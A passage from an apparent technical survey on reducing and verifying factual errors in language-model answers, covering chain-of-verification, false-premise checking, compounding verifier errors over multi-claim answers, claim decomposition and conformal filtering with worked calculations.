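Existence probing covers only the things an answer names. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, extended self-questioning to any factual statement. Their method has four steps, all performed by the same model:

1. The model drafts an answer, which might include "Edith Varrow became a professor in 1931".
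2. It reads the draft and writes questions to test it, such as "When did Edith Varrow become a professor?"
3. It answers those questions.
4. It compares the answers with the draft and writes a corrected version.

If the third step produces 1934, the model can correct the draft. This can work because models often answer a narrow question better than a broad one. In one of the paper's examples, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York but said she was born in Chicago when asked only about her. On list questions like this, about 17% of the names Llama 65B produced were correct, while it answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly.

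The model should not see the draft in the third step, because a draft containing "1931" would make the model more likely to predict "1931" again. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this on biographies, using an automatic version of the *FActScore* measure. In the "joint" version, the model writes and answers the questions with the draft in view. In the "factored" version, it answers each question in a separate prompt without the draft. "Factor+revise" adds a step that compares each answer with the draft before the model rewrites it. The last two columns below are estimates, made by multiplying the average score by the average number of facts.

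| Method (Llama 65B) | Score | Facts per biography | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8% | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor+revise | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

Hiding the draft helped a little, and the explicit comparison helped more. The comparison removed about half of the unsupported facts and roughly one in 20 supported facts. The joint and factored versions deleted more true material for a smaller gain. On the easier of two sets of list questions, the best version roughly doubled precision, from 0.17 to 0.36, but the average number of correct names per list fell from 0.59 to 0.38. Dhuliawala and colleagues call this loss relatively small, though it is more than a third of the correct names.

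They also compared open questions with yes/no questions on the harder lists. With the draft hidden, precision was 0.22 for open questions and 0.19 for yes/no questions, and ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever claim a yes/no question contained. Agrawal and colleagues tried to avoid this same weakness by asking for authors.

These results are mainly of historical interest. Llama 65B had no training in following instructions and learned each step from examples in the prompt. Current models can reason at length before they reply and may already check some of their own statements, so the method would probably improve them less. Hiding the draft from the checker still makes sense, because newer models also predict from the text in their context.

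### Checking the question's assumptions

Sometimes a question contains a false premise. If a question assumes that Varrow won a Nobel Prize, for example, a system can check that premise like any other claim before answering.

Models are less likely to question an unsupported premise when it supplies a number they can use. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added unsupported premises to arithmetic problems. One problem said nothing about money. When the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio" and asked for the total in dollars, the model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When it began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model calculated $42. Across the study, four models called the question unanswerable 8 to 30 percentage points less often when the premise supplied a usable number. Madiraju acknowledges that working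 from a user's premise can be reasonable. But a false premise that makes a question answerable is also the kind most likely to produce a confident wrong answer.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested the obvious remedy, telling the model to look for false assumptions, in a pilot with Llama 3.1 8B. The pilot used real questions from Reddit, 120 with a false premise and 120 without. Under an ordinary prompt, the model contested none of the false premises. When the prompt asked it to point out false assumptions, it contested 74% of them but also 57% of the sound questions. For instance, it wrongly asserted that "Neosporin is not an antibiotic". The instruction made the model object more often without making it much better at choosing when to object.

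Wagner then gave the instruction only for the 35% of questions that a probe flagged as most suspect. The probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations.

| Policy | False premises contested | Sound questions contested |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about every question | 74% | 57% |
| Ask about a random 35% | 26% | 20% |
| Ask about the 35% the probe selects | 42% | 14% |

The random policy shows that the benefit comes from the probe's choices and not simply from asking less often. Wagner repeated the test with Qwen2.5 7B. The probe cut the share of sound questions the model contested from 78% to 16%, but it also cut the share of false premises contested from 76% to 41%, leaving more than half unchallenged.

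In the table, which has equal numbers of both kinds of question, the precision of the challenges (the share that concern a false premise) rises from 56% (74/131) to 75% (42/56). This doesn't support Wagner's description of the result as roughly tripling precision. A model can also challenge a false premise without correcting it. An automatic comparison with reference corrections confirmed only 53% of Llama's explicit challenges to false premises, although it may have missed some valid ones.

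In ordinary use, most questions have no false premise, so false alarms matter more than in a balanced test. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, labelled 100 questions from real chatbot conversations and found false premises in about 13%. At that rate, 84% of the challenges from Wagner's prompt would be to questions with no false premise. With the probe, the share would still be 69%.

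Wang and colleagues compared several ways of checking premises, using five models and four sets of questions. In almost every setting, the methods that did better on false premises did worse on sound questions. A judge model scored each reply from 1 to 5, where 5 means that the reply clearly corrected a false premise or answered a sound question without raising needless doubts. The table gives average scores for Gemini 3 Flash when it answered questions about cancer without outside documents, calculated from the published distributions. The last column assumes that 13% of questions have a false premise.

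| Method | False premise | Sound question | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 2.19 | 5.00 | 4.63 |
| Prompt tuned on both kinds of question | 3.01 | 4.89 | 4.65 |
| Extract each premise and check it | 3.30 | 3.87 | 3.80 |
| First decide whether any premise is false | 4.70 | 1.21 | 1.66 |

The last method catches nearly every false premise because it flags nearly every question, including those whose premises are true. Given these scores, it would beat direct answering only if at least about 60% of questions had a false premise.

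Wang and colleagues conclude that answering directly is best overall, and that weak premise checking lowers performance on general questions. The finding about false alarms is convincing, but the ranking depends heavily on the scoring. Correctness doesn't affect the score for sound questions, so a model that never objects gets 5 on all of them and at least 4.48 overall. The weighting also penalizes a needless objection as much as reinforcing a myth about cancer, which few doctors would accept. The tuned prompt did as well as direct answering while correcting many more false premises. Premise checking may therefore still be worthwhile, but a developer who tunes it only on false premises will probably make it worse for most users.

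To find the cause, Wang and colleagues gave the verifiers premises that people had already extracted. Without outside documents, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93% of the false premises in the cancer questions but accepted only 33% of the true ones. The researchers attribute this to verifiers rejecting whatever they can't prove. Missing evidence is also a problem when a source doesn't address a claim, but here it counts against the user's question.

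Asking the model to sort questions before answering can also make its responses worse. Madiraju told a small model to label each question as one to answer, query or reject before replying. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. The test used only one prompt and one model, so better instructions might prevent these drops.

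An outside source can supply some of the missing evidence. In *Don't Let It Hallucinate*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2025) convert the question into a relation between two things, such as Won(Edith Varrow, Nobel Prize). They then search a knowledge graph, a database of facts in this form, for the closest match. If the match contradicts the question, the system adds a note that the question contains a false premise, and the model then answers. In principle, a gap in the database should not trigger the note, but a language model still has to tell a contradiction from a fact about something else.

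### Repeated errors and recent facts

Self-checking detects an error only if the model gives a different answer the second time. If Llama had learned from a faulty web page that Varrow became a professor in 1931, it would probably repeat that year even if asked many times in separate prompts. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that chain-of-verification can confirm wrong answers for this reason, especially in specialized fields such as engineering. Similarly, Dhuliawala and colleagues' method scored higher than the search-assisted PerplexityAI on common facts but lower on very rare ones, where the model had little knowledge to check itself against.

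The model can also reject things that are true but too recent for its training data. Suppose a new biography of Varrow comes out after the training data ends. The model might well deny that the book exists, and if asked for the author in three separate sessions, it would probably give three different names. Both tests would then mark a real book as fabricated.

None of these experiments measured recent facts separately, so the size of the problem is uncertain. Jung and Gonen provide indirect evidence. They found that a model's tendency to abstain on invented things correlated strongly with its tendency to abstain on rare real things (0.755), and much less with its behavior on common ones (0.322). New things are rare or absent in the training data, so the model should respond to them much as it does to invented ones.

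Web search doesn't always stop a verifier from rejecting true statements. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots with search often recognized that invented things didn't exist, probably because the search found nothing. In Wang and colleagues' tests, though, search barely changed how many true premises Gemini 3 Flash accepted. The share went from 33% to 31% on the cancer questions and from 74% to 76% on questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Those premises were mostly not new, so search may help more with recent events. Using a different model as the verifier doesn't always help either. MiniCheck, a small model built to check claims against documents, accepted only about 11% of the true cancer premises.

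Developers can at least anticipate the problem with recent facts, because they usually know when the model's training data ends. They can have the system use search to check any claim about a later event or publication, and ignore the model's own answer about whether that event or publication exists.

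## How errors on single claims add up over a whole answer

A verifier judges one claim at a time, but a system often has to accept or reject a whole answer. If the system only deletes flagged claims, a verifier with a 5% false alarm rate would remove one claim on average from a biography of 20 true claims. If a single flag is enough to withhold the whole biography, the same verifier will block most error-free biographies of that length.

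### When every claim must pass

The strictest way to combine verdicts is to accept a text only if every claim in it passes. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to sentences and short passages, and *FactLens* (Mitra, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies it to complex claims.

Suppose an answer has *n* claims, *k* of them false, and the verifier has a false alarm rate *a* and a detection rate *d*. To pass the answer, the verifier must clear every true claim and miss every false one. If its mistakes are independent, the probability of this is

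(1 − *a*)^(*n* − *k*) · (1 − *d*)^*k*

The table uses a false alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 80%. The last column gives the false alarm rate at which 90% of fully true answers would pass.

| Claims in the answer | Passes if all are true | Passes if one is false | False alarm rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 86% | 18% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 36% | 7.5% | 0.5% |

In long answers, the verifier still flags the false claim only 80% of the time. In another 12.5% of cases it misses that claim and wrongly flags a true one, so an editor who looked up the flagged claims would find nothing wrong with them. These false alarms make the rule seem to catch more errors in long answers, since only 7.5% of the flawed biographies pass.

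Suppose again that each claim has a 97% chance of being true, so that 54% of 20-claim biographies are free of errors. Measured over whole biographies, the rule's coverage (the share it passes) would be 22%, and its risk (the share of passed biographies with at least one error) would be 12%. For one-claim answers, coverage would be 93% and risk 0.6%.

A verifier that caught every false claim would still block 64% of the fully true biographies if its false alarm rate stayed at 5%. Developers can adjust a verifier to flag fewer claims, and some methods set the cut-off to keep errors within a stated limit, but this usually lowers the detection rate along with the false alarm rate. If the false alarm rate fell to 0.5% and the detection rate to 60%, about 90% of the fully true biographies would pass, but so would 36% of those with one false claim.

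### When mistakes cluster

Errors in checking the claims in an answer are unlikely to be independent, because the claims share a subject and often a source. If a search for Edith Varrow returns a page about someone else with the same name, the checker may mark most of the true claims about her as false.

Suppose the verifier wrongly flags 1% of true claims in nine out of ten biographies, but 41% in the tenth, which is about an obscure person. The average is still 5%. Now 74% of fully true biographies pass (0.9 · 0.99^20 + 0.1 · 0.59^20), about twice as many as before, but almost none of those about obscure people do. Biographies with one false claim also pass twice as often, 15% of the time, because the verifier wrongly flags a true claim in fewer of them.

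(1 − *a*)^*n* is a convex function of the false alarm rate *a*, so if that rate varies between answers, the average pass rate is higher than the average false alarm rate would suggest. The 36% is therefore a lower limit, as long as false alarms are independent within each answer. A verifier that flags either every claim in an answer or none would pass 95% of true biographies. Where a real system falls between 36% and 95% can't be determined from claim-level rates, so developers need to measure the pass rate on whole answers.

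For the same mathematical reason, repeated checks are less useful than they seem. *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation* (Zhang, Roy and Yang, 2027) had language models judge whether database queries answered users' questions. Another model had translated the questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Of 305 queries, 243 were wrong, and GPT-5.6 Sol caught 25.1% of the wrong ones in a single judgment. Repeating the judgment about four times per query on average, and rejecting a query if any run rejected it, raised this to 34.2%. Four independent judgments would have caught about 69%.

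False alarms recurred even more consistently. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 55 of the 62 correct queries in a single judgment and also 55 under the repeated scheme. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have accepted only about 38 under the repeated scheme. These estimates are rough because the number of repeats varied, but the model clearly tended to make the same mistakes each time.

A common remedy for false alarms is to have a second verifier check every flagged claim, and fail the claim only if both flag it. If two verifiers with the original rates made independent mistakes, 95% of the true biographies would pass, but so would 34% of those with one false claim. A second run of the same model would probably repeat many of the false alarms and help much less.

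### Rules that allow some failures

A system can also accept an answer with a few flagged claims. The table shows the effect on a 20-claim answer, again assuming independent mistakes, a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% detection rate.

| Flags allowed | Passes if all claims are true | Passes if one is false | Passes if five are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 7.5% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 74% | 45% | 0.3% |
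| 2 | 92% | 79% | 3% |

Allowing two flagged claims per answer, or 10%, still blocks answers with many errors. But it hardly distinguishes an error-free answer from one with a single error, because an error-free answer of this length gets one false alarm on average.

A limit on the share of false claims also depends on how the splitter counts. Mitra and colleagues point out that if the splitter repeats one false claim three times, a mostly correct answer can appear mostly wrong. Repeating true claims makes the false share smaller, but under the all-must-pass rule each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that the FActScore of the same biographies changed with the splitting method. In Magomere and colleagues' tests, the FActScore prompt produced an average of 22.9 claims per text, and their own splitter produced 8.1. If each claim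 had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a true text would pass the all-must-pass rule 31% of the time with 22.9 claims and 66% with 8.1.

Weighting claims by importance restores some of the strictness for the claims that matter most. Suppose a system uses Kartáč and colleagues' harm weights and accepts a text if at least 90% of the total weight passes. In a leaflet with one drug dose rated 5 and 19 minor claims rated 1, the dose counts as much as about 50 minor claims and holds 72% of the weight. The leaflet fails if the verifier flags the dose or at least seven of the minor claims. A fully true leaflet passes about 95% of the time. One with a wrong dose passes 20% of the time, and one with a wrong minor detail passes about as often as a true one.

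The ratings are less certain than this example implies. The veterinary experts agreed less about harm (0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about whether the source supported a claim (0.62), and the models most often chose a rating of 4 and underused 5. A one-point difference can change whether a text passes. In a text with ten other claims, all rated 4, a flagged dose holds 15% of the weight if it is rated 5, and the text fails, but it holds 9% if it is rated 4, and the text passes.

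Many verifiers give each claim a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. If the lowest score decided the verdict on the whole answer, that verdict would depend on the verifier's worst mistake. To avoid this, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) use the harmonic mean in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, which is the number of claims divided by the sum of 1/*s* over all scores *s*. They accept a text if the result is above 0.5.

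A low score pulls the harmonic mean down sharply, but less so in a long answer. If every other claim scores 1, a single claim with score *s* makes the answer fail only if *s* is at most 1/(*n* + 1), which is 0.25 for three claims and about 0.05 for 20. A claim with a score of 0.15 would therefore make a three-claim answer fail, but not a 20-claim biography.

A verifier that often gives extreme scores makes this rule almost as strict as requiring every claim to pass. With 19 scores of 1 and one of 0.01, the harmonic mean is only 0.17. Magomere and colleagues seem to have run into this problem when they switched from MiniCheck, the verifier they had trained their splitter to work with, to ClearCheck. On long chatbot answers with about 30 claims each, macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts) fell from 59.2% to 18.7%. They attribute the drop to the length of the answers and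 to ClearCheck's very confident scores, which led the system to reject too many answers. A geometric mean, which they use during training, would be far more lenient, giving 0.79 for the same 20 scores.

### What goes wrong at each stage

The calculations so far include only the verifier's errors and treat the list of claims as correct. In a real pipeline, the splitter, the search and the combination rule also introduce errors.

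Splitting an answer into claims can turn a condition into a claim. Mitra and colleagues give the example of a sales forecast that holds if growth in 2024 matches growth in 2023. A splitter might extract the claim that growth was the same in both years, which was only a condition in the text. If growth differed, the verifier would rightly refute that claim, and the whole forecast would fail the check. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* recommends dropping any extracted claim that the original text doesn't support. This would remove the invented claim, but it can't restore a claim that the splitter left out.

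Hu and colleagues tested how much such faults matter by having GPT-4o look for them and revise the list of claims. On a set of ChatGPT answers, this raised the balanced accuracy of FActScore-style splitting from 57.9% to 67.0%. Judging each answer as a whole gave 65.3%, so poor splits explained all of the disadvantage of checking claim by claim in that test.

Errors in the evidence also add up, because each claim usually needs its own search. If 2% of searches return misleading evidence, and they do so independently, about a third of 20-claim answers will have at least one claim with misleading evidence.

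The verifier can also misread good evidence. *Think Right, Not More* (Chungkham et al., 2025) describes a true claim that money sent home by Kenyans abroad exceeded 400 billion shillings in 2021. One source gave that figure and another gave the equivalent in dollars. The model mistook this for a disagreement and labelled the evidence conflicting. The researchers found that models misread or over-analysed the evidence in about 34% of a sample of 100 claims.

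Finally, an answer can combine its parts wrongly even when each part is right. In one of Zhang, Roy and Yang's queries, an early step kept rows that had no match in another table, and a later step turned each of them into an extra row in the result. Both steps matched their descriptions, so the model accepted them when it checked them separately, but it rejected the query when it checked them together.

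### When splitting beats judging the whole

Hu and colleagues describe the balance between these costs and the benefit of easier judgments with two formulas. *A*(*k*) is the verifier's accuracy on a text of complexity *k*, which falls as *k* rises. For a whole text of complexity *k*ₒ, with a chance *e* that the search misleads the verifier, accuracy is

*A*(*k*ₒ) · (1 − *e*)

For the same text split into pieces of complexity *k*ₛ, it is

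*A*(*k*ₛ) · (1 − *E*₁) · (1 − *E*₂)

where *E*₁ is the error that splitting adds and *E*₂ is the accumulated error from all the searches.

Suppose one search misleads the verifier 5% of the time, while splitting the text and searching several times spoils 15% of judgments. Splitting would then improve a weak verifier that is 70% accurate on whole texts and 88% on pieces from 66.5% to 74.8%. A strong verifier that is 90% accurate on whole texts and 93% on pieces would drop from 85.5% to 79.1%. The formulas explain why splitting can help or hurt, but they can't predict which will happen in a particular case because Hu and colleagues did not measure the error terms. The formulas also count the verifier's own mistakes only once, although it judges every piece. If a text passes only when all its pieces pass, this understates the harm from splitting.

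Their experiments fit the general idea. The table gives balanced accuracy for three verifiers of different strengths, on single sentences from Wikipedia and on ChatGPT answers about twice as long.

| Text | Verifier | Whole | VeriScore split | FActScore split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| Wikipedia sentences | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
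| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

MiniCheck already judged single sentences well, and splitting them sharply lowered its accuracy. Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weak verifiers and harm strong ones. These figures only partly support that conclusion, because the VeriScore method slightly improved GPT-4o-mini, the strongest verifier in the test. The number of claims each method produces also seems to matter. On the ChatGPT answers, VeriScore produced about five per answer and FActScore almost nine.

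The researchers also varied answer length and the number of pieces separately, using chatbot answers of one to nine sentences. For a single sentence, F1 fell from 0.94 when the verifier checked it whole to 0.85 when they split it into nine pieces. For nine sentences, F1 was 0.62 for the whole text, 0.73 with six pieces and 0.62 with nine. For longer texts, they suggest using fewer claims than sentences, which is much coarser than the usual one fact per claim.

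Other studies support the same conclusion. *MiniCheck* (2024) split claims into two to four facts each and found almost no change for GPT-4 and mixed results for smaller verifiers. Mitra and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and found that splitting helped more as the number of sub-claims increased. They supplied the evidence with each claim, which avoided the errors that extra searches would have added.

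An answer can also be split too little. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that verifiers do not perform best on fully atomic claims, and it trains a small program to decide how far to split. When Magomere and colleagues tested this method, it produced fewer than two claims per text. On long chatbot answers, it accepted 94% of the supported answers but rejected only 8% of the unsupported ones. With their own splitter, the corresponding figures were 61% and 50%. The first method still had the higher macro-F1 as they report it (67.6% against 59.2%), so a single score can hide a failure to reject unsupported answers.

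### More judgments or smaller pieces

A system that splits a text into four parts gets four chances to find an error. Most comparisons with whole-text judging don't separate this advantage from the benefit of judging smaller pieces. Zhang, Roy and Yang separated the two by running the whole-query check as many times as there were parts in the split query.

| Method | Wrong queries caught | Correct queries accepted |
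|---|---|---|
| Whole query, one judgment | 25.1% | 88.7% |
| Whole query, repeated | 34.2% | 88.7% |
| Split query | 39.9% | 85.5% |

Splitting caught 14.8 percentage points more of the errors than a single judgment, but repetition alone accounted for 9.1 of those points. The smaller pieces added the other 5.7 points, less than half of the gain, and led to two more false rejections.

Splitting queries further mostly traded one kind of error for another. When the researchers split each query into about eight parts instead of checking it whole, the three models they tested caught 27 to 35 percentage points more of the wrong queries but accepted 29 to 35 points fewer of the correct ones. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the average of these two rates changed by less than three points at any level of splitting, so splitting further had much the same effect as making the verifier stricter. Only GPT-5.6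 Sol had a clear best setting, at about four parts.

A check with many false alarms can become less accurate overall when it is applied to each part of an answer. One method tests a database query by having a model invent a small database and the result the query should return, then running the query on that database. It wrongly rejected 33 of 62 correct queries when it checked each query as a whole, and 46 when it checked each part. Checking each part also caught more of the wrong queries (90.5% instead of 77.4%), but balanced accuracy fell from 60.5% to 57.4%.

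Zhang, Roy and Yang use a related calculation to decide how far to split a text. If mistakes are independent, the combined verdict is right at least as often as the product of the parts' reliabilities. If judging the whole text at once were 70% reliable, guaranteeing the same reliability by this formula would require 84% reliability on each of two parts, 91% on each of four or 98% on each of 20. Their program therefore splits a part further only if the pieces would be sufficiently easier to judge.

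People may benefit more than models from splitting queries into parts. In a study with 20 students who knew SQL, participants caught 4 of 11 errors in whole queries and 10 of 11 in split ones, and they accepted all six correct queries either way. The sample is tiny. Participants also spent nearly twice as long on the wrong queries when they were split, so some of the improvement may come from the extra time and attention.

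### Matching the evidence to each claim

Unlike the database queries, most factual claims need outside evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) covers 399 complex claims posted on Twitter during breaking news events. The researchers split these into 1,169 sub-claims, and annotators gave each one a verdict and marked the passages in news articles that justified it. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, then judged the claims as true or false. The researchers left out claims that remained unverified, nearly a third of the total.

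| Information given to the model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole claim with all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims with correct verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims with correct verdicts, matched evidence for each | 0.627 |
| Sub-claims without verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.581 |
| Sub-claims without verdicts, matched evidence for each | 0.549 |

When the model was given correct verdicts on the sub-claims, its F1 improved significantly only if each sub-claim also came with its own evidence. Without those verdicts, splitting the claim lowered the score even with matched evidence. Akhter and colleagues' main finding therefore depends on correct verdicts, which a real system doesn't have. On two other datasets, which had neither verdicts nor matched evidence, splitting lowered macro-F1 from 0.755 to 0.688 on one and made no significant difference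 on the other (0.737 and 0.725).

The researchers also replaced the correct verdicts with predicted ones. With Qwen's own predictions, macro-F1 was 0.596 with matched evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence. They calculated these scores on a smaller test set, so the scores can't be compared directly with the 0.564 for whole claims. But the gap between the two scores suggests that matched evidence makes the final judgment less vulnerable to wrong verdicts on the parts.

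Akhter and colleagues also argue that errors spread less if the verifier abstains on doubtful sub-claims. They compared Qwen, which labelled 16% of sub-claims unverified, with a smaller network that labelled 35% unverified. The smaller network judged sub-claims much less accurately (a macro-F1 of 0.458 against 0.569), but with matched evidence its verdicts led to a final score of 0.584, nearly the same as Qwen's. This makes sense because an "unverified" label leaves the final judgment open, whereas a wrong refutation pushes it in the wrong direction. Abdaljalil and colleagues' pipeline for scientific claims can also abstain on doubtful sub-claims.

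The evidence for this is thin, though. The cautious network did not beat Qwen, its final scores varied widely between runs, and it identified only 4% of the false sub-claims, compared with 31% for Qwen. With repeated evidence, both led to final scores of about 0.44. Abstention also helps with the compounding problem only if the rule for combining labels treats "unverified" differently from "refuted".

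### Why the experiments disagree

Splitting claims into yes/no questions can also draw attention to the wrong details. Chungkham and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B verify numerical claims by generating ten lines of reasoning for each and using a trained model to choose the best one. Splitting the claims lowered macro-F1 from 53.2% to 51.8%. When the system took a majority vote instead, the score barely changed (46.2% and 46.4%).

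Most of the loss came from claims with conflicting evidence, for which F1 fell from 40.3% to 35.2%, while F1 for false claims rose slightly. The researchers blame questions about side issues, which distracted the model from the main point. They also suggest that ten lines of reasoning already cover the aspects of a claim, leaving little for the questions to add. A drop of 1.5 points with one small model is weak evidence against splitting claims in general, but it is a good reason not to check every detail of a claim that has one central figure.

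The strongest result in favor of splitting comes from Kartáč and colleagues, who compared automatic scores for segments of veterinary answers with expert scores. The correlation was 0.760 for their split method but only 0.455 when Gemini 3.6 Flash scored whole segments in one step. However, this comparison favors splitting from the start, because the experts never scored whole segments. The researchers calculated the expert scores from ratings of single claims, using the same formula as their own method.

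These studies conflict less than they first appear to. Splitting the text worked best when it was long, the verifier struggled to judge it as a whole, and each piece came with suitable evidence. It worked worst on short claims that the verifier could already judge, or when the extra pieces added irrelevant questions and repeated evidence. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of measure, since finer splitting nearly always catches more errors but also rejects more correct answers.

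A system can judge a query both as a whole and in parts. In Zhang, Roy and Yang's tests, rejecting any query that failed either check caught 110 of the 243 errors, compared with 97 for splitting alone, and added at most two false rejections.

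## Choosing a cut-off for which claims to keep

A system that scores claims and deletes the doubtful ones needs a cut-off. If developers pick a round number such as 0.5, they won't know how many errors will get through. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) uses a small set of labelled answers to find a cut-off that keeps errors within a chosen limit. This is called conformal filtering, after conformal prediction, a statistical method for putting error limits on any model's output.

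### Ten labelled biographies

The error limit α is the share of answers that may still contain a false claim after filtering. To set the cut-off, a developer collects *n* answers, splits them into claims, scores each claim and has people label it true or false. For each answer, the developer then finds the lowest cut-off that would remove every false claim, which is the score of its highest-scoring false claim. The final cut-off is the *k*-th lowest of these *n* scores, where

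*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The system keeps only claims that score above the cut-off.

Suppose a team labels ten biographies and accepts an error limit of 20%. The highest-scoring false claims in the ten biographies have these scores:

0.12, 0.18, 0.25, 0.31, 0.36, 0.44, 0.49, 0.55, 0.62, 0.90

Here *k* is ⌈11 × 0.8⌉ = ⌈8.8⌉ = 9, so the cut-off is 0.62. At a limit of 10%, *k* is 10 and the cut-off rises to 0.90. The table applies both cut-offs to invented scores for the claims about Edith Varrow.

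| Claim | Score | 20% limit | 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Leeds | 0.95 | Kept | Kept |
| Catalogued the mosses of the Pennines | 0.80 | Kept | Removed |
| Became a professor in 1931 (false) | 0.58 | Removed | Removed |
| Named two new species | 0.45 | Removed | Removed |

At a limit of 5%, *k* would be 11, but ten labelled answers give only ten scores, so the system would have to remove every claim. With *n* labelled answers, the strictest usable limit is 1/(*n* + 1), so a 5% limit needs at least 19 labelled answers and a 1% limit needs at least 99.

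The method works because a new biography from the same source is no different from the ten labelled ones. Its own highest-scoring false claim is equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the combined ranking. If it falls in the lowest nine, the cut-off removes every false claim, and the chance of that is 9/11, or 82%. In general, if there are no ties,

1 − α ≤ P(every kept claim is true) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1)

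The lower bound holds however poor the scores are, but with random scores the filter would delete many more true claims. To get their most promising score, Mohri and Hashimoto had GPT-4 write five more answers to the same question and counted how often those answers supported the claim.

Researchers labelled 50 GPT-4 answers from each of three sources: biographies, competition mathematics and Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. About a quarter of the biographies were entirely true, and raising that share to 80% meant removing about half of the claims. In each of the other two sets, around 75% of answers were entirely true before any claims were removed. Removing about a quarter of the claims on Natural Questions, or a tenth in mathematics, raised that share by about 15 percentage points.

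### What the guarantee covers

The 82% is an average over both new questions and possible sets of labelled answers, not the chance that each filtered biography is correct. That chance may be much lower for an obscure person and much higher for a film star.

A cut-off can also miss its target because of which answers happened to be labelled. If many teams each labelled ten biographies and set a 20% limit, about 38% of them would get a cut-off that falls short of 80% in the long run, and 15% would fall short of 70%. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their answers into 25 for setting the cut-off and 25 for testing it, and the results had a standard deviation of about nine points. Some of that variation comes from the small test sets, but a team that labels a few dozen answers once and then uses the same cut-off for months should expect to miss its target by several points in either direction.

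A cut-off can also meet its target on average but miss it for individual topics. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) set one cut-off for answers about inventions and landmarks, which met the target overall but was too strict for inventions and too lenient for landmarks. They then used the wording of each prompt to predict how strict the cut-off should be, which brought both topics closer to the target. This method needs several hundred labelled answers per topic, far more than the original method.

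The guarantee also depends on the labels being correct. Mohri and Hashimoto counted subjective claims as true and unverifiable ones as false, and a team that chose differently would get a different cut-off from the same answers. The guarantee does not hold if users' questions differ from the labelled ones, a problem that *CoFact* addresses by reweighting the labelled answers.

### Empty answers

An answer with no claims left contains no false ones, so the guarantee counts it as a success. If *c* is the share of answers that keep at least one claim and *s* is the share of those that are entirely true, the success rate is

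(1 − *c*) + *c* · *s*

A system that emptied 95% of its answers and left an error in every other one would therefore meet a 5% limit.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, propose four measures that expose this:

- The non-empty rate is *c*, the share of answers that keep at least one claim.
- Non-vacuous factuality is *s*, the share of non-empty answers that are entirely true.
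- Sufficient correctness is the share of filtered answers that still contain enough correct information to answer the question.
- Conditional sufficient correctness compares the number of sufficient answers after filtering with the number before.

They tested the filter on biographies of 601 people, 1,050 mathematics problems and 1,000 Natural Questions. The model that wrote the answers always received a text with the information it needed, such as the person's Wikipedia page, so an empty answer was always a failure. On all three sets, strict limits made the output much less useful because the filter often left little or nothing. On the biographies, no scoring method kept many of the true claims at those limits.

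Better scores helped somewhat. Showing the scorer the same reference text preserved more true claims on every set, especially at strict limits. Numerical scores worked better than yes/no verdicts, probably because a yes/no verdict splits the claims into only two groups. Larger scoring models did not reliably do better. At a 5% limit, the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did as well as the 32-billion version on all three sets. On the biographies, even smaller models built to judge whether a text supports a statement matched or beat the general ones, and they take much less compute to run. In mathematics, the general models left fewer answers empty.

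Conditional sufficient correctness can never be lower than sufficient correctness. Both count the same filtered answers, but sufficient correctness divides by all answers, while the conditional measure divides only by those that were sufficient before filtering. Chen and colleagues found that the conditional measure was consistently higher for the Llama models and take this as a sign that filtering largely preserves useful content. The gap doesn't support that conclusion, because it reflects how often the original answer was insufficient. It was wider for mathematics and Natural Questions, where more answers were insufficient before filtering. On the biographies, more of the shortfall in sufficient correctness must come from the filter itself.

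The labels in these tests came from gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. It agreed with each of two graduate students on about 77% of 200 claims, while the students agreed with each other on only 73%. Because the labels are this uncertain, the difference between a 5% and a 10% limit is less meaningful than it appears.

### Answers built from several searches

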